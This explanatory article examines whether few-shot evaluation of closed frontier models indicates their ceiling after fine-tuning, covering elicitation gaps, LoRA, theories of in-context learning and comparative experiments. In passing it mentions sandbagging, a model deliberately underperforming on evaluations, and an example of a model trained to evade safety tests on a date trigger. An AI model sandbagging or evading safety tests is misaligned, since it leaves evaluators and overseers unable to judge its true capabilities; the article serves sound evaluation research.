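# Few-shot evaluation as a proxy for the fine-tuned capability of closed frontier models

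## What the two measurements are and what one can say about the other

Few-shot evaluation tests a language model, without changing it, by putting k solved examples of a task in the prompt, adding an unsolved one, and scoring what the model writes next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the task, which often raises its score well above what prompting gives. Outsiders can reach the most capable closed models only through the developer's service, where they can usually send prompts but have little or no way to train the model. They then use the few-shot score as a proxy for the score after fine-tuning.

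Substituting few-shot evaluation for fine-tuning matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, these tests need to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, which may be far above what the model does when someone simply asks.

Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next piece of text, across trillions of pieces. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further so that it follows instructions or reasons at length. Evaluators of closed models nearly always test the post-trained version.

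### One task as a prompt and as a training set

Suppose a city council wants to route messages from residents to one of four departments: roads, refuse, noise or parks. A prompt with three examples might read:

> The bin on Mill Lane has been full since Friday → refuse
> There is a hole in the road outside number 12 → roads
> Drilling next door starts at five every morning → noise
> A branch has come down across the playground →

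The model continues the text, and the evaluator counts the answer as right if the next word is "parks". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this kind of test standard with GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They called the setting zero-shot when the prompt held only an instruction, one-shot when it held a single example, and few-shot when it held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They used the term "in-context learning" for the improvement that comes from the prompt alone. Prompts can now hold far more text, and many-shot prompting uses hundreds or thousands of examples.

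The same pairs can form a training set, say 2,000 rows of message and department. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to the correct department for each message, and adjusts the weights to raise it. Afterwards the prompt needs only the new message. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model answers each message several times, a checker gives one point for the right department and none for a wrong one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The two methods are much the same for one-word answers but differ on long tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, where many solutions can be good and nobody may have written down the best one.

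Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so most people outside the laboratories use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with W + BA. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. One square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries. At rank 2, the corresponding A and B have 49,152 in total.

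In an appendix, Hu and colleagues also compare the two measurements for GPT-3. On MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-3 scored 40.6 per cent with six examples in the prompt and 89.5 per cent after fine-tuning. On RTE, a related test, the figures were 69.0 and 85.4. These results are old, come from a base model and rely on few examples in the prompt, but they show that the two measurements can differ widely.

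### The few-shot score, the ceiling and the gap

The few-shot score, F_k(M,T), is model M's average score on unseen items of task T when the prompt contains k solved examples. It also averages over which examples the evaluator picks and their order. The instructions and the scoring rule stay fixed.

The fine-tuned ceiling, C_B(M,T), is the best score that M can reach on T by any training and prompting within a budget B of data, compute and skill. If P(B) is the set of all procedures that someone with that budget could carry out, and S is the score on unseen items, then

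C_B(M,T) = the maximum of S(p(M), T) over all p in P(B).

The elicitation gap is C_B(M,T) − F_k(M,T). Evaluators have used the term for some years. An example evaluation protocol from METR (2024), an organisation that tests frontier models, included guidance on estimating capabilities when there might be "elicitation gaps".

The ceiling has no meaning without the budget. Unlimited training includes continuing pre-training until almost nothing of the original model is left, and at that point a weak model and a strong one of the same size would have much the same ceiling. Even a small budget can be too large if it includes direct training on a simple target. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives the example of a model that must evade safety tests by responding to the date 2024 in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model,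 could probably learn that from direct training, so success would be little evidence of what GPT-2 could do before the training.

The budget also has to be that of a specific actor, because a council clerk with 20 labelled messages and a company with 200,000 messages and a team of engineers face different ceilings on the same model. For threats from people, Redwood Research compares the testing team's labour and skill with those of the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than lone terrorists do. It cannot stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will go on finding better methods after the test is over.

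Any single fine-tuning run gives only a lower bound on the ceiling, because another run in the set P(B) may do better. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but only with the right settings. The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and people often use the full fine-tuning rate by mistake, according to the company's *LoRA primer*. LoRA also did clearly worse when applied only to the attention matrices, which is how Hu and colleagues had applied it. Someone who followed their original recipe would have got a lower score with no sign in the result that anything was wrong. Even with the right settings, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on datasets too large for the added matrices to absorb, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*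 (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure.

The training data can also limit a model's performance. Redwood Research points out that models may do worse by imitating people than by following their own strategies. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training the agents on the participants' demonstrations might have removed a useful habit.

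The lower bound holds only if the test items are absent from the training data and the test is large enough. With 100 items and a score of 80 per cent, the standard error is 4 points.

### Five claims under one word

People who call the few-shot score a proxy for the ceiling may mean any of five things.

1. Lower bound: the ceiling is at least as high as the few-shot score.
2. Closeness: the ceiling lies within a few points of the few-shot score.
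3. Ranking: if one model beats another with examples in the prompt, it also has the higher ceiling.
4. Prediction: some fitted relation turns few-shot scores into ceilings, including for models that played no part in the fit.
5. The negative claim: if many examples in the prompt fail to produce good performance, fine-tuning will fail too.

The lower bound is true by definition as long as the budget covers the k examples, since prompting with them is one of the procedures in P(B). But it applies to the best score those procedures can reach, and a badly run fine-tune can easily score below the prompt it was meant to improve on. The other four claims are empirical, and evidence for one may not support another. Invented scores for four models on one task show how some of these claims can hold while others fail.

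| Model | Few-shot score | Fine-tuned score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 85 | 35 |

If the fine-tuned scores are taken as the ceilings, the few-shot scores rank the models perfectly and predict each ceiling exactly, as 60 plus half the few-shot score. But the correlation of 1.0 between the two columns does not reveal that closeness and the negative claim both fail. The few-shot scores are 35 to 50 points below the ceilings. If an evaluator had decided that 60 marks a dangerous level, all four models would pass as safe on their few-shot scores but exceed that level after training.

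The fitted line predicts a ceiling of 82.5 for a fifth model with a few-shot score of 45, which is a reasonable guess if that model resembles the others. But for a model that scores 90, it predicts an impossible 105 out of 100. Few-shot scores can also be close to the ceilings and still rank the models differently. If two models have few-shot scores of 80 and 81 and ceilings of 84 and 83, each score is within 4 points of its ceiling, but the model with the lower few-shot score has the higher ceiling.

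In safety work, a high few-shot score is enough to raise an alarm because, by the first claim, the ceiling can only be higher. A low score is reassuring only if the fifth claim, the negative one, holds, and showing that takes evidence from models that someone has both prompted and fine-tuned. Reassurance is therefore harder to get, particularly since a low score may also come from sandbagging (performing below one's ability on an evaluation).

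### When the ceiling is the quantity of interest

The clearest case is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can train them on any data, without the developer filtering it or monitoring the training. A second case is a fine-tuning service, where the developer trains the model on a customer's data and sells access to the result. The customer has fewer options than a thief, because they can use only data that passes the developer's checks and training methods that the developer offers.

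In the third case, the developer itself keeps improving the model between evaluations, so a test from March may describe a model that users no longer have in June. METR (2024) recommended a safety margin to account for this as well as for theft, and ran preliminary experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how much modest further effort might improve performance. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have brought out latent capabilities in models long after release. Redwood Research argues that if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve, so the margin has to cover only the gains made before the next test. After a leak, repeating the evaluation would not help, so the margin has to cover later gains as well.

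In other settings the prompted score is the right measure, and the ceiling would mislead. A council choosing between two services that it will only ever prompt needs to know how well they perform when prompted. The same holds for a threat assessment of a closed model with secure weights and no fine-tuning service, where the most a user can do is find the best prompt. The relevant number there is still a ceiling, but it is the highest score reachable without training. A single ten-shot score is a lower bound on that ceiling too.

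Between these cases, evaluators have to decide how much effort a test deserves. Guidelines from METR (2024) suggest starting with very basic elicitation, then separating the remaining failures that more work would easily fix from those it would not. If the council's model answers "waste" where the scheme has "refuse", that fixable failure should hardly count against its ability. METR based this advice on experience and had not tested it in a full evaluation. The post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weak elicitation for now, provided the developer is running the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. That leaves open how a developer relying on weak elicitation would know that the threshold was near.

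### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can raise a score by elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, or by teaching, which gives it a new one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain that the difference matters for risk because a latent ability may need very little data and compute to surface, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. Teaching a missing ability needs more of both, and the amount is easier to predict. They also note that a model with a latent ability and a model without it may have the same zero-shot score.

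To tell them apart, they measure how much information the training puts into the model. They feed in the training examples one at a time and, before each update, record how many bits the model would need to encode the correct label, which is more when the model gave that label a lower probability. From each of these counts they subtract the average number of bits the finished model needs per label on unseen examples. The sum of the differences is the excess description length.

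Suppose two models learn to label 1,000 of the council's messages. Both start by guessing among the four departments, at 2 bits a label, and finish at 0.2 bits. The first reaches 0.2 bits after five examples because it only had to learn which labels the council wanted. Its total is 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits. The second improves in a straight line over the whole set, and its total is about 900 bits. These numbers are invented, but *Bits That Count* reports the same pattern in real models: elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one.

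Computing the measure requires training the model, which is a drawback for closed models. The total also depends on the training procedure, so changing the learning rate can change it.

Some researchers think that nearly everything post-training does is elicitation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this position after an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples brought a model level with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It argues that the reasoning ability was already in the pre-trained weights, and that pre-training therefore sets the true ceiling on performance. The first claim is plausible, since 1,000 examples are very few to learn reasoning from. The second is too strong, because an absent ability cannot, by definition, be elicited, but a larger training budget might still teach it.

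The type of training doesn't settle whether a capability was elicited or taught, either. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue against the common view that supervised training only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. ("Creation" is their word for what is here called teaching.) Demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a model behaviour that it would never have produced itself. When a penalty keeps the model close to where it started, reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers that the model could already give. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is its reward and β the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 1 per cent of attempts and makes one particular mistake in 50 per cent. With a reward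 of 1 for the solution and 0 for the mistake, the solution becomes more common than the mistake once β is below about 0.26. On a benchmark that allows one attempt, this would look like a new ability, although 300 attempts before training would have produced the solution about three times.

Li and Liu define elicitation relative to what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation therefore depends on a budget, as the ceiling does, and the line between elicitation and teaching shifts with how much effort counts as practical.

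The distinction also affects how much examples in a prompt can help. A few may be enough if the model already has the ability and the examples only have to show which task it faces. Donoway and colleagues contrast this with tasks made of many separate pieces, each of which has to appear at least once. If the council used 50 arbitrary department codes, it would take about 225 randomly drawn messages on average to cover them all, and a prompt with 20 examples could show at most 20.

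## What theory says about examples in a prompt and updates to weights

Researchers have two main theories of in-context learning, and the few-shot score looks like a better proxy under one than under the other. In the first, the model does something like fine-tuning on the examples as it processes the prompt, so its few-shot and fine-tuned scores should be related. In the second, the examples only help the model identify which task it is facing from those it learned in pre-training, so a low few-shot score is weak evidence about what it could learn from further training.

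### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which calculates how the error on the examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) shows that a simplified attention layer can make the same prediction as a model that has taken one such step, without any change to the layer's own weights.

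Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention layers to let one position in the text draw on others. Query and key matrices turn each position into a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. A value matrix produces a third vector for each position, and the layer adds these vectors up, weighted by the scores. Before this sum, standard layers apply a softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one. Linear attention, a simplified version, omits the softmax.

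Suppose the prompt contains two examples, (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → 3, and the new input is (1,1). The model to be trained predicts w·x, its weights w start at (0,0), and the loss is half the sum of squared errors.

- **Gradient descent.** The gradient is the sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ over the examples, which is −2(1,0) − 3(0,1) = (−2,−3). A step of size 1 moves the weights to (2,3), and the prediction for (1,1) is 2 + 3 = 5.
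- **Linear attention.** The dot product of (1,1) with each example's input is 1. The layer multiplies each score by that example's label and adds the results: 1×2 + 1×3 = 5.

Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so in their version gradient descent and attention both give 2.5 for a step of size 1 and 5 for a step of size 2. They agree because both compute the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Gradient descent combines the examples into weights and then applies those weights to the new input, while attention compares the new input with each example and then combines the results.

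Both routes can give the same wrong answer. If we add a third example, (1,1) → 5, which follows the same rule as the other two, a step of size 1 overshoots to weights of (7,8), and both routes predict 15. Several smaller steps would reach the correct weights, (2,3). In the construction, each step takes one layer, so K layers can carry out K steps.

The same team also trained small transformers on freshly generated linear regression problems to see whether they would learn this solution on their own. On 10,000 test problems, one trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction after rescaling. Deeper models outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs. Restoring the softmax made the match worse. In the two-example problem above, one softmax layer with the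 same weights could only return a weighted average of 2 and 3, but the right answer for (1,−1) is −1.

A later result does not depend on linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that running a transformer block with examples in the prompt is equivalent to running it without them after a small change to the weights of the layer that follows attention. In its simplest form the algebra is short. Let a be the vector that attention passes on for the new message alone, a + d the vector when examples come first, and W the matrix that multiplies it next. Then

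W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ/|a|²) a.

The change to W has rank one, as does the smallest LoRA update. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to the blocks of a deeper model but leaves models trained on language for later work.

This equation shows that a prompt can act like a weight update, but the proof doesn't show that it is the update fine-tuning would produce, so the equation is weaker evidence for the proxy than it looks. It holds for any text in the prompt, including wrong or irrelevant examples. Each message also gets its own change to W, because a and d depend on the message, whereas fine-tuning produces one change that has to work for all messages.

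### Recognising a known task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the structure of the pre-training text. A document usually has a hidden theme, which they call a concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer the concept, and it can make the same inference from a prompt that lists names and nationalities. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

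p(answer | prompt) = the sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model gives a 1 per cent prior probability to the concept "sort messages by department", and each example in the council's prompt is ten times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives. The probability of the right concept rises to 9 per cent after one example, 50 after two, 91 after three and 99 after four. Further examples barely raise it, as we would expect if the prompt elicits a concept the model already has.

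Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, under two main conditions. Each example must carry enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated examples, a pattern that is rare in natural text. The task's concept must also be among those that generated the pre-training data.

They tested the second condition on synthetic data, where they controlled every concept. Small transformers trained on text from five concepts did better with more and longer examples in the prompt. But when the prompts came from five other concepts, in-context learning failed.

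### Tasks absent from pre-training

On the Bayesian account, examples in a prompt cannot teach a model a concept that has a prior probability of zero. More examples only raise the probability of the nearest concept the model has. This limit is less restrictive if concepts can be broad. For example, a task with made-up department codes could fall under the concept of looking up an answer in a list, which is common in ordinary text even though the codes are new. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by recombining familiar operations such as copying and reordering.

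Under the gradient-descent account, a model can learn a new task from its prompt if it can fit the task in the few steps its layers provide. Each of von Oswald's test problems had a new rule, but each model had trained on other problems of the same simple kind, either linear functions or sine waves. Performance also fell when the inputs came from outside the training range, as it did for gradient descent with a step size tuned to that range.

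Which account fits better may depend on how varied the pre-training was. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on limited sets of regression tasks. Models trained on a small set followed the Bayesian account, but those trained on a large, still finite set learned new tasks from the prompt in a way that Bayesian inference could not fully explain. Language models train on far more varied material, so they are probably not confined to tasks they have already seen, though outsiders cannot check which tasks a closed model saw in training.

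Neither account supports the claim that fine-tuning will fail wherever many examples in the prompt fail. Further training may teach a missing concept, and if the model needs more steps than it has layers, fine-tuning can supply the additional steps.

### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the constructions show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, not what language models actually do. The trained models in that research were trained on lists of input-output pairs, while a language model acquires in-context learning from ordinary text. The constructions also require unrealistic weights. For LLaMA, a family of Meta models from 2023, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros.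 Another matrix would have to change with the number of examples, and its entries would become infinite for a prompt with no examples.

The order of examples is a further problem because real models are sensitive to it, while the sum in the worked example is the same whichever pair comes first. Gradient descent on a whole batch also ignores order. In LLaMA-7B, reordering eight examples changed the prompted output much more than the result of fine-tuning, even with fine-tuning methods that update the weights in small batches.

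Shen and colleagues prompted and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples and compared the ten most likely tokens under each method. These tokens matched more closely between two orderings of the same prompt than between the prompted and fine-tuned models. With so few examples, fine-tuning was usually less accurate than prompting, probably because the model overfitted. On a news classification task, fine-tuned accuracy rose from 42 per cent with eight examples to 69 per cent with 512.

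These results count heavily against an exact equivalence in real models, but they do not rule out a looser one. The team could test only a few of the places where a smaller model might be learning inside the large one, and they accept that the universal claim they argued against may be too strong. Real models also pose a problem for the Bayesian account. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner gives "roads" a 60 per cent chance, the average of its forecasts after each possible next example, weighted by how likely it thinks that example is, must also be 60 per cent.

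Few-shot scores can serve as a proxy for fine-tuned scores if the two are correlated, even if few-shot prompting and fine-tuning work differently. The objections remove a theoretical reason to expect that correlation.

### A claimed bound on the difference

In *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, Sharma (2025) claims the much stronger result that a base model with the right prompt can approximate any supervised fine-tune of itself to within any chosen error ε. The error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. For typical tasks, he says it is on the order of 1/√N for N examples.

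The theorem assumes that the base model has unlimited context and computation, that transformers with such resources are Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation), and that the prompter has the fine-tuning dataset. Four further theorems give the number of examples needed, up to a constant factor, for an allowed failure probability δ.

| Task | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Next token in m contexts, vocabulary of V tokens | (mV/ε²) log(m/δ) |
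| Linear classifier with d input dimensions | d/ε |
| Linear classifier, with examples chosen for each input | (1/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Text of l tokens, with examples chosen for each context | (l log V/ε²) log(1/δ) |

In the main proof, fine-tuning is a computable procedure and a Turing-complete transformer can carry out any such procedure, so the base model can reproduce the result from a prompt. But Turing-completeness holds for the architecture with suitable weights, and a given base model may not have them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes the more general point that a transformer needs specific parameters to implement an algorithm.

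Even if some prompt could program the model this way, a plain list of examples may not. To show that such a list is enough, Sharma relies on a theorem by Xie and colleagues, which requires the task's concept to be in the pre-training data. Their main results cover the limit of infinitely many examples and the effect of longer examples, but do not give the 1/√N rate.

The four sample-size theorems guarantee an error of ε + η rather than ε, where η is the error the model makes in learning from its prompt. Sharma assumes that η is small and leaves measuring it to future work, though it is the quantity an evaluator most needs to know. The theorems would still be true if a model ignored its examples altogether, but η would be large.

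For text, the required data is also far too large to fit in a prompt. In the paper's example, with 100 contexts, a vocabulary of V = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the prompt needs 4.6 billion samples. At one token each, they would fill a million-token context 4,600 times. The samples must also come from the fine-tuned model, and an evaluator who had that model would not need a proxy. The appendix derives a requirement that grows with V² but states it as growing with V. A tighter standard argument does give V, so the stated size can be justified.

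The smaller bound for text is harder to defend. With one context and one output token, it covers the same problem as the first bound in the table, but it requires about 5,000 samples instead of 23 million. The number is lower because the derivation limits the error on each possible text separately, although the distance it is meant to bound adds up the errors over all texts.

The classification results are more realistic because the roughly 500 examples needed for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 would fit easily in a current prompt. But the results apply to linear classifiers, which are much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, and they still depend on η. The paper therefore does not establish that prompting comes close to fine-tuning for a real model with a finite context.

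### Limits on what any prompt can do

Other proofs show that prompts cannot always do what weight updates can. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a case with a simple transformer and two training examples. Adjusting the weights of the layer after attention lets the transformer memorise both examples, but no prompt of any length can, even one made of freely chosen numbers instead of words.

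Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of input-output pairs any transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and is capped however long the prompt gets. Earlier proofs that prompts can do almost anything used specially built weights. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one of those constructions would need a prompt longer than 10^(10^640) to memorise two short pairs.

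*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every task using ordinary text prompts of practical length. Counting bits shows why some such limit must exist. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, and assigning a message to one of four departments takes 2 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt can specify arbitrary labels for at most about 7,800 messages. Real departments assign messages by rules that take far fewer bits to convey, so the limit matters mainly for tasks made of many unrelated facts.

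Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. An evaluator who has tried many prompts therefore has only a lower bound on what prompting can achieve.

### What the theory leaves out

Fine-tuning takes many more steps than the constructions allow. A model with 80 layers could carry out at most 80 gradient steps in one pass, and fewer if it needed some layers for other work. Training on 2,000 messages for three epochs in batches of eight takes 750 steps. A model that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for every token, which might allow more steps, but none of these proofs cover that case.

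Fine-tuning can also use more data than a prompt can hold. At 30 tokens each, the company's 200,000 messages come to 6 million tokens, six times the million-token context in Sharma's discussion. The training program can go through them repeatedly, updating the weights after each batch.

The two methods also differ in which parts of the model's computation they can change. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), a prefix of trained vectors scales down what an attention layer draws from the input and adds information of its own. Some researchers consider this a severe limitation. The paper gives reason to doubt that it explains prefix-tuning's poor results on recent models, since longer prefixes do shift attention considerably. Fine-tuning can change every matrix in every layer, including the query, key and value matrices, and so alter how the model compares and processes all later inputs.

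Both accounts of in-context learning also assume that someone has supplied solved examples. Reinforcement fine-tuning does not need them, so it can make a model more likely to produce solutions that no one could have put in a prompt.

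## Experiments that prompt and fine-tune the same model

Researchers can't determine from theory how far apart the prompted and fine-tuned scores will be, so the evidence has to come from models they have both prompted and fine-tuned. Most of these are small open-weight models, and a few are closed models that the developer's staff or paying customers could fine-tune. The experiments measure the fine-tuned score minus the prompted score. A single training run may fall short of the ceiling, so a positive difference is only a lower bound on the elicitation gap. If the difference is negative, the prompted score is the better lower bound on the ceiling.

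### From GPT-3 to cheap fine-tuning

GPT-3's few-shot scores were usually lower than those of fine-tuned systems, but OpenAI did not release its weights, so most researchers compared it with other models that had been fine-tuned. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that typical comparisons set GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, against a fine-tuned model with 350 million. Any difference in scores then combines the effects of the method and the model.

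*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022), the best-known case for low-compute fine-tuning, also compares a fine-tuned model with a different prompted one. It fine-tunes T0, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a wide mixture of tasks written as prompts. The method, T-Few, keeps T0's weights fixed and trains a small set of vectors that scale its activations. Training runs for 1,000 steps of eight examples, with the same settings for every task. The paper tests T-Few on nine datasets that T0 had not trained on, covering sentence completion, logical inference, pronoun reference and word meaning. With 20 to 70 training examples per dataset, T-Few scored 72.4 per cent. GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger than T0, scored 66.6 per cent with as many examples in its prompt.

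But T0 scored 66.9 per cent with no examples, so it was already level with GPT-3 before it was fine-tuned on the new tasks, which added 5.5 points. T0 also got worse as Liu and colleagues put more examples in its prompt, probably because its earlier training had used only prompts without examples. The model T0 was made from could learn from examples, but it scored only 49.6 per cent. Post-training can thus raise a model's scores while making it worse at using examples. Evaluators should therefore also test post-trained models without examples and keep the higher score.

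T-Few scored 75.8 per cent on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, compared with 73.5 per cent for the human baseline and 62.7 per cent for GPT-3 with a prompt. Training on one dataset took about half an hour on a single GPU and cost about $2. If the fine-tuned ceiling is defined as what a lone actor could achieve with a few dozen examples, it certainly includes fine-tuning on this scale.

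In the same experiments, the fine-tuned score depended heavily on the training method. Liu and colleagues tried a dozen or so methods on the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, using the same data. In one round of tests, the average score ranged from 49.8 per cent for a method that trains 100 vectors placed before the input to 64.1 for their own method. Full fine-tuning reached 63.3 and LoRA 62.6. Someone who had tried only the worst method would have underestimated the model's ceiling by at least 14 points. That method scored so low even though the team had experimented with its settings to try to match better results that others had reported.

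### The same model with the same 16 examples

Mosbach and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models, seven sizes of Meta's open-weight OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same text. Each model got 16 examples, either in the prompt or as a training set. The tasks were the inference tests MNLI and RTE, and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. They dropped MNLI's "neutral" items so that every task had two possible answers. Because both methods are sensitive to wording and the choice of examples, they repeated each test with ten different sets of examples and, for most tasks, three wordings.

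The two methods performed about equally well on new items from the same datasets. With a prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 71.4 per cent on MNLI and 61.7 per cent on RTE, and its best runs reached 74.9 and 66.8 per cent. On QQP, most prompted models scored lower than they would have by always giving the more common answer, and only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models scored higher than that baseline. Prompting and fine-tuning therefore agreed on QQP too, but their both failing with 16 examples is weak evidence about the best score the model could reach.

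The team also tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that merely count shared words when judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. After 16 examples from RTE, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by an average of 12 points for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 11 for the 13-billion model, but fell 2 points behind for the 30-billion model. With examples from MNLI, the leads were 9, 8 and 0 points. Fine-tuning therefore had no average advantage at the largest size, but individual runs varied a lot. Only 4 of the 10 prompted runs of the 30-billion model did well on HANS after MNLI examples.

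For those figures, the team stopped each training run at the point where accuracy on ordinary items was highest. When they instead picked the stopping point by accuracy on HANS, smaller fine-tuned models also did well. A trainer who knew what kind of hard case to expect could do the same without the full test set, because 50 HANS examples were enough to pick a good stopping point.

Giving each method 16 examples makes the comparison fair, but people who fine-tune a model rarely stop at 16. OPT's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, and 32 examples from RTE exceed it. Fine-tuning could use up to 128 examples, and the larger models kept improving as examples were added. Hu and colleagues reported a 49-point gap on MNLI between fine-tuning GPT-3 and prompting it with six examples. That gap probably owes more to the amount of training data than to any advantage of fine-tuning itself.

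### Prompts with thousands of examples

If the amount of data explains most of the gap, longer prompts should close most of it. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B, whose context window holds 4,096 tokens, or about 100 to 160 of the paper's examples. It also tested versions that other groups had trained further to handle 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. The five main tasks all resemble the council's but have more labels. Banking-77, for instance, involves sorting messages from bank customers into 77 categories.

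The table gives the best accuracy found, in per cent, for each of three ways of filling the prompt. "Retrieved" means a search program picked the training examples that shared the most words with each new message.

| Task | Labels | Random examples, 4,096 tokens | Random examples, 80,000 tokens | Retrieved examples, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| TREC, finer labels | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
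| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

With the 80,000-token version, going from 10 random examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. A ten-shot score on such a task is a very poor guide to what the model can do, even without fine-tuning. Retrieval did about as well with a short prompt, but it has to search the whole labelled set, which is about 10,000 messages for Banking-77. An evaluator with that many examples can use either method to get a much higher prompted score without access to the weights.

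Bertsch and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same data, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. With few examples, prompting usually beat LoRA. On most tasks LoRA never beat the long prompt, even with more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning beat it on most tasks, but only with far more data. On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither beat prompting with the same number of examples.

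The team kept the version of each fine-tuned model that scored highest on the test items, which inflates its score. Other choices held fine-tuning back. The team chose the LoRA settings on Banking-77 alone and used them for all five tasks, although Thinking Machines found LoRA very sensitive to its settings. They also replaced the model's usual output layer with one that chooses among the labels, and this new layer had to learn each label from data. The longest prompts could only go to the long-context versions, so the models compared were not quite identical. With 250 test items, an accuracy near 88 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so small leads are not evidence of a real difference. The safest reading is that on sorting tasks like these, a prompt with 1,000 or more examples comes close to what a routine fine-tune gets from the same examples.

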